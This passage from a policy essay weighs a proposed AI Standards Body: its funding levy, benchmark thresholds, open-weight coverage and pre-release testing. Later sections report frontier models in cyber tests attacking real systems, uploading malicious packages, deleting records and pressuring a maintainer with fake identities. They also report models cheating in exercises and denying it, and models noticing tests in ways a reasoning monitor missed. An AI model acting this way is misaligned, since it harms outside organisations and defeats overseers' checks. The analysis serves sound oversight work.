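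This looks more like poor procedure than favouritism, and an AI testing body could easily make the same mistake. Laboratories will challenge any failing grade, and the Standards Body will lose those challenges if it can't show exactly what it ran and why the result counted as a failure. The hearing officer told FINRA's staff to consider keeping the exact documents they had relied on. For a model test, that would mean keeping the model version, prompts, outputs and scoring. The overseer could also use these records to repeat a sample of tests, including some that models had passed. That is the only good way to find out whether a long run of passes reflects safe models or a lenient examiner.

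### An illustration of the levy

An illustrative budget of $200 million a year would pay for 200 technical staff at the Standards Body, at $500,000 each including benefits, and leave $100 million for computing, security and everything else. That is about twice the budget of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had about £66 million (roughly $90 million) a year as of 2025. It is also 20 times the $10 million maximum that Congress allowed in 2024 for the office that became CAISI, and about a sixth of FINRA's budget.

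The five laboratories below and their revenues are imaginary. The last column shows what each laboratory would pay if the bill were split in proportion to revenue, with no laboratory paying more than a quarter of the total.

| Laboratory | Annual revenue | Equal shares | By revenue | By revenue, capped at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $40 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| B | $40 billion | $40 million | $66.7 million | $50 million |
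| C | $12 billion | $40 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| D | $6 billion | $40 million | $10 million | $37.5 million |
| E | $2 billion | $40 million | $3.3 million | $12.5 million |

Equal shares keep any one payer from dominating, but E would pay 2% of its revenue and A less than 0.1%. A start-up whose model crossed the Frontier-class threshold would owe tens of millions of dollars, which fits poorly with Hassabis's hope that laboratories will regard the designation as prestigious.

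Dividing the bill by revenue is fairer. Each laboratory pays about 0.17% of its revenue, close to what brokers pay FINRA. But A then supplies half the budget, and A and B together supply five-sixths. If A withdrew during the voluntary stage, the Standards Body would have to halve its spending or double everyone else's bill. A would hardly notice the money, since its annual contribution is less than one day's revenue. This imbalance is the main danger in the arrangement, because the Standards Body's managers could feel pressure to please A even if A never threatened to leave.

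A cap is of limited help. It would cut A's share to a quarter, but the smaller laboratories would have to make up the difference. E's bill would nearly quadruple, and E and D would pay more than seven times A's rate.

A reserve would do more good. FINRA aims to hold at least a year's spending and had $2.3 billion in its reserve portfolio at the end of 2025. With a reserve of $200 million, the Standards Body could replace A's contribution for two years. But FINRA's reserve originally came from selling its interest in the Nasdaq stock exchange. The Standards Body would own nothing comparable, so the laboratories would have to fund the reserve at the start.

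How much each company pays would also depend on which revenue the levy counts. Most of Alphabet's income comes from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell AI. A levy on total revenue would make Alphabet, Hassabis's employer, one of the largest payers. A levy on AI revenue would likely lead to long arguments about how much of Google's search business counts. The levy could instead be based on computing power used for training, but laboratories would then pay more for running extra safety experiments unless the formula excluded them.

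### Keeping the payers at a distance

A compulsory levy, with its formula written into law, is the best protection against a payer that threatens to leave, but Congress would have to pass it. Until then, the laboratories could sign multi-year contracts and pay in advance, with no right to a refund. Three years of the illustrative budget would cost $600 million, which the largest companies could afford. A laboratory's refusal to commit for more than a year at a time would suggest that it wanted to keep the option of leaving.

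Pooling the money means that no tester depends on the particular company whose model it is testing. But pooling does not address the laboratories' shared interest in quick, cheap and predictable tests. Public funding would, but CAISI's small appropriation is a reason to doubt that Congress would provide enough. Annual appropriations would also give politicians another way to punish the body for an unwelcome result.

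An intermediate option, which Hassabis does not discuss, is to charge the large businesses that buy access to frontier models. They depend on those models being safe and would have less reason than the developers to want a lenient test, though they too would complain about delays. Similarly, the accounting board that inspects auditors gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on the listed companies and brokerages whose accounts the auditors check, not from the audit firms.

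Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want to separate the writing of safety specifications from testing infrastructure and evaluations, in both organisation and funding. Only neutral, non-industry funders would pay for the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The laboratories would fund shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.

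This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because writing standards is cheap. Thirty specialists at $500,000 each would cost $15 million, which a modest appropriation or a few foundations could cover, while industry paid for the expensive computing. The proposal conflicts with Hassabis's plan on one point, because he would have the Standards Body develop its first evaluations in consultation with the Frontier Labs, and companies can influence a standard through their advice as well as their money. Whoever writes the specifications will need that advice, since the laboratories know their models best. The writers should therefore publish what each company asked for and whether it got it.

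Even if the specifications are funded separately, whoever runs the tests still has some discretion. Testers decide how many hours to spend trying to draw out a dangerous ability, and if they don't try hard enough, they can miss it even when the standard is good. Neutral funding may also be hard to find, because some of the philanthropists who pay for AI safety work have invested in AI companies.

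### Hiring against the laboratories

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect the scarcest resource to be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way. Hassabis's main argument for industry funding is that it would pay for these people. FINRA's experience suggests that the money would help only up to a point. FINRA aims to match market pay, and its chief executive received $3.61 million in salary and incentive pay in 2026, but it admits that it can't fully match what some firms offer, especially in shares.

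The gap in AI is far wider. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. The Standards Body can't match such offers and shouldn't try to. One bonus would use half of the illustrative budget, or pay more than 400 FINRA employees for a year at the 2023 average.

The body could still offer testers access to models from every laboratory before release, which no company can offer, and a say in whether those models reached the public. The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited on public-sector pay, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A few dozen excellent people may be enough to design the tests, with less specialised engineers running them. The US National Laboratories, which Hassabis wants to involve in national security testing, already employ experts on nuclear and biological weapons.

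Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink an already small pool of candidates. A two-year ban on former laboratory employees would be reasonable for directors, because the board needs only a dozen or so people and can find some of them in universities, but it would exclude many of the best testers. Testers could instead give up their shares in AI companies and not test their former employer's models for a year or two. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, so testers may have to put them in a blind trust. FINRA already uses a blind trust for the bank and brokerage securities it owns directly in its reserve.

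The rules for staff who leave matter at least as much. A tester who hopes to join OpenAI soon has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A long unpaid ban on joining a Frontier Lab would put off applicants, but the Standards Body could pay departing testers to wait six months. At the salaries in the illustration, this would cost $5 million a year, or 2.5% of the budget, if 20 people left each year. Staff on loan from the laboratories would be cheaper and would know the models well, but they would later return to their employers. They could help build the testing tools but should have no part in grading.

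## Which models and companies would be covered

Under Hassabis's proposal, the Standards Body would set the benchmark thresholds that make a model Frontier-class and its developer a Frontier Lab. These thresholds could apply to open and closed models from any country. They would affect how many models the body has to review, and therefore the size of the levy and the number of testers.

The exemption for lesser models depends on the model, not the company, so even Google could release a small, cheap model without review. By contrast, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Hassabis's approach makes more sense as a safety rule, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue, but it is harder on start-ups with frontier models.

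Hassabis expects companies to want the label, which he told Axios would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". That seems plausible for a young company, since the label would officially confirm that its model belongs with Google's and OpenAI's, and customers and recruits would notice. But the appeal depends on the review being voluntary. Once a model has to pass before its developer can sell it in the US, a company near the threshold may prefer to score just below it. Some brokerages seem to have managed the number that triggers FINRA's "restricted" label in a similar way.

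### Capability or computing power

Existing laws mostly use a different measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Developers can contest the EU's presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results.

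On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the count covers the later stages of training as well as the first. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic had said only "most", so its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

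This is awkward for the American laws, because a company can apparently work at the frontier while many of its models fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish similarly argued that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs would miss capable models if regulators used no other criterion, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. Anthropic's recommendation deserves some credence because it would cover more of the company's own models.

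Lowering the compute threshold brings in models that nobody needs to worry about. Outside estimates put the training compute of the original GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over Anthropic's proposed threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run on a good laptop, now comfortably beats it on general capability. Hassabis's approach avoids this problem by measuring what a model can do.

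Compute still has two practical advantages. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, and it can't lower that figure by having the model answer badly. But outsiders have to take the developer's word for the figure, since most laboratories keep their totals secret from competitors.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using another measure, pretraining loss, to set limits on development. It shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan notes that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A coverage rule based on pretraining loss would therefore have a serious gap, because it would miss improvements made in that second stage. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it said that the base model was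 the same as GLM-5.2's and that "every gain comes from post-training", as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A threshold based on pretraining loss would have treated the two models as identical.

### What happens when the cut-off moves

Hassabis names no benchmarks, but a public index can show how his rule might work. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), giving more weight to the more informative tests. It set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table applies four illustrative cut-offs to six models released between June and August 2026, using Epoch AI's data from 1 September.

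| Model | Developer | Open weights | ECI (90% interval) | 160 | 157 | 155 | 152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | No | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | No | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Yes | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google DeepMind | No | 157.1 (155.2–159.6) | Exempt | Covered | Covered | Covered |
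| Grok 4.6 | xAI | No | 156.2 (154.5–158.3) | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Yes | 152.0 (150.2–154.0) | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |

With a cut-off of 160, only Anthropic and OpenAI would be Frontier Labs. Google DeepMind would not, because its highest-scoring model in the data, Gemini 3.7 Flash, fell below 160. A cut-off of 157 would add Google DeepMind and Moonshot, a Chinese start-up. Across Epoch AI's whole list, a cut-off of 155 would cover eight companies and 152 would cover nine. A cut-off of 150 would also cover the American start-up Thinking Machines, though only because of Inkling-Small, since the larger Inkling scores slightly lower.

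So an eight-point difference in the cut-off determines whether the rules cover two developers or most of the well-known ones in the US and China. The scores aren't precise enough to support such a large difference in coverage. Every model in the table has an interval that includes at least one of the cut-offs, and Kimi K3 is ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash by a fifth of a point. A company that missed or crossed a cut-off by so little would have good grounds for an appeal.

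In March 2026 OpenAI was the only company with a model above 157, but by mid-August four companies had one. If the Standards Body kept the threshold fixed, its workload would keep growing. Hassabis wants regular updates to "keep pace with evolving AI capabilities", which suggests that the threshold would rise.

Suppose the rule covered every model within six points of the best one. Epoch AI's trend has the frontier rising 14 points a year, so a model that led the field on its release would drop out of coverage about five months later, though it would be no less dangerous. The rule would also tend to miss open-weight models, because Epoch AI found in May that the best of them trailed the closed frontier by an average of eight points in the first months of 2026. A threshold that moves with the best model would do more for the label's prestige than for safety. If the purpose is to catch dangerous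 abilities, the threshold should stay where the danger begins, and the Standards Body should raise it only when there is evidence that society can cope with models at the old level.

### Where a benchmark rule can go wrong

Benchmarks become less useful for identifying leading models as scores rise. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, according to Understanding AI. By 2025, GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2%. The practical ceiling is about 93% because roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A threshold of 85% would have identified a leading model in 2023 but been of little use to regulators two years later.

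Hassabis would replace such benchmarks, but replacing them can change who qualifies even if the models stay the same. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. A switch from public to private tests could therefore exempt several open-weight developers. Epoch AI's scores also shift slightly whenever it recalculates them with new data. The Standards Body would need to keep each version of its rule unchanged for a stated period, so that a company can't suddenly become a Frontier Lab because of someone else's test results.

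A more basic problem is that Hassabis doesn't say who would run the qualifying benchmarks. Before release, often only the developer has the model. If the developer doesn't run the tests, or reports only the flattering results, there is no reliable score. Epoch AI won't score a model with fewer than four benchmark results, and it guards against selective reporting by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards. But outsiders usually can't test a model until it is available, which is too late for a review before release.

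A compute threshold would help here. Any developer whose training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations could be required to submit benchmark scores, which would determine whether the model needed a full review. If a developer submitted nothing, the Standards Body could presume that the model was Frontier-class. Developers of harmless models would fill out a short form instead of waiting 30 days. An efficient developer might still train a Frontier-class model with less compute than the threshold, so existing Frontier Labs should have to report scores for every major new model, regardless of how they trained it.

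A single general score can also miss a model that is dangerous in one field. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own domain, and it publishes a separate index for cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 is a mild example. The US government's CAISI judged it similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, but similar to the more recent Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. A cut-off of 154 on Epoch AI's general index would cover Opus 4.6 but exempt GLM-5.2.

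Mismatches could be far worse in biology. A model that designs DNA sequences may be unable to answer an ordinary exam question, and it may well come from a university, the kind of developer Hassabis expects to be exempt. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, addressed this by setting a much lower compute threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hassabis refers to thresholds on a set of benchmarks, so the Standards Body could do something similar by covering any model that scores high on a single dangerous ability.

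### Open-weight models

Hassabis would include open-weight models, but the White House's voluntary framework reportedly did not cover them as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. How much this difference matters depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also used simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an entire attack by itself. One of these attacks takes 32 steps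 across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older.

The lag on autonomous attacks is therefore nearer seven months than four, although AISI considers this result weaker than the one for short tasks because it used fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. An October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, based on the newer GLM-5.3, puts the cyber gap at six to seven months. Nobody yet knows whether open models will match the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April as quickly as they matched earlier ones.

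A review can do the most good before the weights are public. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work, Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, two days after Hassabis's essay, and planned to publish the weights at the end of the month. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described the 2.8-trillion-parameter model as a possible rival to the best American systems. Hassabis counts his 30 days back from "release" without saying whether he means the launch or the publication of the weights. The Standards Body should treat publication of the weights as a release in its own right because it cannot be undone.

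Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't monitor or ban users, who can often easily remove any training to refuse harmful requests. A reviewer who finds a serious problem at this stage can warn software companies and hospitals, and perhaps get American cloud services to stop offering the model, but copies on private machines will keep working. Tests of closed models can still help, because defenders have perhaps half a year after a new ability appears in the best closed model before something similar is free to download.

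Holding weights back means losing the benefits of open models. AISI points out that organisations can run these models without sending data to a provider, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change, and that some safety research needs access to the weights. The case for a review is strong only above the capability threshold, and a rule that treated every open release as suspect would give up much of this for little gain.

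Modified copies are harder to deal with. GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can add without changing the base model, and anyone with the weights and enough money can attempt the same. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each. If Hassabis's definition is read literally, a university that fine-tuned Kimi K3 for chemistry would be a Frontier Lab, and a company that only hosted a copy might be one too.

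Reviewing every modified copy of a model would be impractical. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat whoever modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold spares hobbyists, but it could miss a modification that uses little compute and adds a dangerous skill. It would be better to address this risk in the original review, where testers could assume that somebody will remove the safeguards and train the model further. Companies that modify models commercially on a large scale could then submit new benchmark scores.

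### Models that stay inside the company

The review Hassabis describes comes before a release, so a model that is never released would not trigger it. Its developer could still be a Frontier Lab, because his definition depends on having a Frontier-class model, whether or not the company sells it. Hassabis would encourage such a company to protect its systems and vet key staff, but nobody outside the company would have to examine the model.

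Anthropic's December charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model already scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. OpenAI's chart also included an unreleased model from November.

A model used only by its developer can't help outsiders write malware unless somebody steals it. But laboratories use their best models to do AI research, which is how the "recursively self-improving systems" that Hassabis worries about would emerge. A company could in principle go through several generations of these internal models before it had anything to submit for review. It would even have a slight incentive to keep a model in-house, because it could avoid the review and still benefit from the model's work.

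Anthropic has offered a partial remedy. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. This is voluntary and covers only Anthropic. The Standards Body could ask the same of every Frontier Lab, and it could start its review when a model first passes the benchmarks or when staff begin using it widely, whichever comes first. Labs would object, with some reason, to showing outsiders a product months before launch, because those secrets are so valuable. But if the review waits for release, the developer will often have been relying on the model for months by then.

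## How a model would be tested before release

Suppose a laboratory plans to release a Frontier-class model on 31 March and submits it for testing on 1 March, the earliest date the voluntary stage would call for. Hassabis names the dangers testers should look for but gives no timetable for the weeks before release. The calendar below is one way to fit his plan into 30 days.

| Day | Step | In the essay? |
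|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The laboratory hands over the finished model, a copy without safeguards, its own test results and a draft model card | Only the sharing of the model, "up to 30 days" ahead |
| 1–3 | Testers record the exact version and check that the test environment is sealed | No |
| 4–14 | Testers measure what the model can do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields | Yes |
| 4–14 | Federal agencies and the National Labs help with tests that bear on national security | Yes |
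| 10–18 | Testers give the model long tasks to carry out alone, and look for deception and attempts to bypass safeguards | Yes, as something the tests "could" do |
| 19–20 | The laboratory receives the findings and can dispute them | No |
| 21–27 | The laboratory fixes what it can, and testers repeat the affected tests | No |
| 28–29 | The Standards Body gives its conclusion | Only for the compulsory stage, when a model must pass |
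| 30 | The laboratory releases the model and publishes the model card | Yes, with the model card as an encouraged practice |
| Later | The laboratory and the Standards Body deal with critical vulnerabilities | Yes |

This calendar leaves little time to fix problems found near the end. Fable 5 became publicly available again 19 days after the June order, with a new filter against one jailbreak technique. A laboratory that learned of a similar problem on day 20 would probably miss its release date, though during the voluntary stage it could release the model on time with the fix only partly tested.

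How much testing would have to be repeated after a fix depends on the kind of fix. Adding a filter outside the model leaves the model's abilities unchanged, so testers would only have to repeat their attacks on the safeguards. Retraining changes the model itself, so most of the results from the first two weeks might no longer hold.

Laboratories also keep changing their models after release. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, warn that certifying a system once doesn't work if the system changes between measurements. The Standards Body could ask for a short retest whenever a laboratory retrains a released model or removes one of its filters.

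### What the tests would measure

A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get dangerous help from the public version. A model with dangerous capabilities can still be hard to misuse, which is what Anthropic aimed for when it added strong safeguards to Fable 5.

Hassabis lists dangerous capabilities but doesn't say whether a model that has them could pass if its safeguards were good enough. A laboratory could never sell a sufficiently capable model to the public unless safeguards counted, and if they do count, the pass mark has to specify how strong they must be.

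Setting a pass mark is harder than it sounds, because the mark needs to state how many attempts the attacker is allowed. In November 2026, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single chemical-weapons request would break a model's safeguards at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, which real ones aren't, an attacker who made 20 would have a 69% chance of success against Gemini and a 25% chance against GPT.

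Cyber capabilities are the easiest dangerous capabilities to test, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. ExploitBench, for instance, gives a model a known vulnerability and measures whether it can build a complete working exploit. Biological capabilities take longer to test well. An exam on laboratory methods takes hours, but passing it is weak evidence that the model would help a real person do the work. A trial comparing novices with and without the model would give better evidence but would probably take more than a month. The Standards Body could run such trials on models that are already public, then use quick tests to judge whether a new model is much more capable.

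Hassabis wants agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, to be tested for deception and for attempts to get around safeguards. AISI has already found related behaviour. In July 2026 it reported that all five leading models it checked had cheated in cyber exercises and that few admitted it when questioned (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating also distorts capability scores, since a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can do the task.

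### Keeping the tests current and secret

Hassabis would update the tests, perhaps quarterly at first, and retire benchmarks on which the best models all score near the maximum. This would keep the tests useful but make results harder to compare. A model submitted in late March and another in early April could face different tests, and the second developer would object if its model failed a test the first never took. Running the old and new versions side by side for a quarter would show how much of any change in scores came from the change in tests.

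The Frontier Labs would help write the first tests, so a developer could train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the score would then overstate the model's general ability. To prevent this overfitting, Hassabis proposes that the Standards Body eventually write held-out tests without the labs. Gray Swan already keeps the questions in its 17 benchmarks private for this reason.

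A test is hard to keep secret once it has been used. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could read the questions. The Standards Body could run the model on its own computers, but it would then have to guard a copy of the trained parameters. The developer could instead promise by contract not to record the tests, which would be much cheaper and probably good enough for most tests, though not for classified ones.

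Held-out tests also conflict with a laboratory's right to contest a bad result. FINRA's hearing officer sent the Spartan case back partly because the firm had not seen the calculations, and a laboratory that failed a secret test would make the same complaint. As a compromise, the Standards Body could give the government overseer the full record and the laboratory a sample of the questions, then retire those questions.

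Hassabis also wants the Standards Body to promote third-party auditors, who would help with assessments and develop new benchmarks. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that research centres sponsored by the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors for the government's own testing scheme. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work. They would suit the Standards Body too, at least for cyber tests.

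### What Hassabis asks of the laboratories

Hassabis would encourage Frontier Labs to publish model cards, which give technical details of a model. He would also have them maintain strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and fund enough safety and security research. He does not make any of this a condition of passing.

Security should probably be a condition, because a model could do well in every test and still cause great harm if a thief copied the version without safeguards. Testing the model would not reveal that its developer had poor security, so inspectors would have to visit. Model cards are easier to check, because the Standards Body could compare the draft with its own results and ask for corrections before release.

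Hassabis suggests that the agent tests could check whether a model adds digital watermarks to the images it generates. This is an odd item on the list because watermarks help people spot fake pictures but have little to do with cyberattacks or pathogens. Users of open-weight models may also be able to remove them.

### What CAISI and AISI do now

The American and British governments already test models before release, with the laboratories' consent. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow classified testing and assessment after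 release. Much of Hassabis's voluntary stage therefore already exists on a small scale.

President Trump's June executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added another route by letting developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days. Six weeks later, Hassabis proposed the same maximum. But the order's 30 days end when a developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public can use it. The order concentrates on cyber capabilities, while Hassabis would also test for biological and other dangers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models the order covers.

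Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. When the White House finalised the framework on 3 August, it also did not disclose the document, the test metrics or a start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A non-profit sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration, which then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

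CAISI has also become less open. In late June a letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test findings. CAISI did publish at least one more assessment, produced jointly with AISI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and before the planned release of its weights. That is encouraging evidence that testers can produce useful findings in much less than 30 days. But by November CAISI had stopped publishing research, still had no permanent leader and had staff reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

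AISI publishes more, but it depends on the goodwill of foreign companies and their government. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model to AISI. The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

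Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Hassabis's voluntary stage would have the same weakness. Even without a new law, a contract could improve on this by requiring each laboratory to submit every Frontier-class model and give testers a minimum number of days.

### When tests reached real systems

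In 2026, several models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its records and found three more cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In September, Anthropic reported a fourth in a detailed assessment.

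All four Anthropic cases came from exercises, built by the same outside company, in which a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve hidden information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in such tests.

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. After reaching the internet, the model registered an account with PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems, which probably belonged to security companies that scan new packages, installed it. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter a real company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

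Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. It may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns. The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

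Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task.

AISI had a similar accident. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

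This time the internet connection was deliberate, as Anthropic noted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI allowed it because a human attacker would have internet access. Closing the connection makes a test safer but less realistic. Testers who want both safety and realism will have to build convincing copies of the internet or allow access only to selected sites.

The Standards Body would run the same kind of test on the most capable models of every Frontier Lab. If it relied on one supplier for its test environments, a single misconfiguration could expose several companies' models at once. It should check each environment before use and monitor the tests as they run. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began.

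The Standards Body would also need a plan for its own accidents. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and resumed most evaluation work only at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If passing the review were compulsory, a two-month pause could delay every frontier release in the US, and the body would face strong pressure to restart too early. A second qualified tester, perhaps one of Liu's research centres, would reduce that pressure.

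### What a month of testing can miss

Anthropic had full access to its own models, but its audits before release gave it no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its first search for incidents covered about 141,000 test records and missed the January case. Staff found that case only in August, while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR is now investigating under an initial agreement of eight weeks. An outside tester with 30 days and many other things to check would probably do worse.

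Rare behaviour is especially hard to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs at AISI. If the runs were independent, that result would be consistent with a true rate from under 0.1% to about 15%. Even if the true rate were one in 35, there would be a 36% chance of not seeing the behaviour in another 35 runs. AISI's runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used.

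A report that gave only a "pass" would leave all of this out. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy complain that the uncertainty in AI test results goes unreported. The Kimi K3 assessment included 95% confidence intervals for its exploit results, and the Standards Body could easily fix the problem by requiring the same for every score, along with the number of runs.

More runs wouldn't help if a model recognises that it is being tested. Such a model may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or worse if it treats the harm as make-believe. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took those actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30% figure may therefore overstate the danger outside a test by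 an unknown amount.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Hassabis wants tests to ensure that people can follow it. This is worth requiring, but the Mythos 5 incident shows why testers can't take that reasoning at face value. In its written reasoning, the model clearly labelled evidence as coming from the real internet in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they classified 79% of it as real.

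Anthropic also found that a new automatic monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Testers should therefore grade what a model did and treat its explanation as a clue.

### Protecting the Standards Body and its findings

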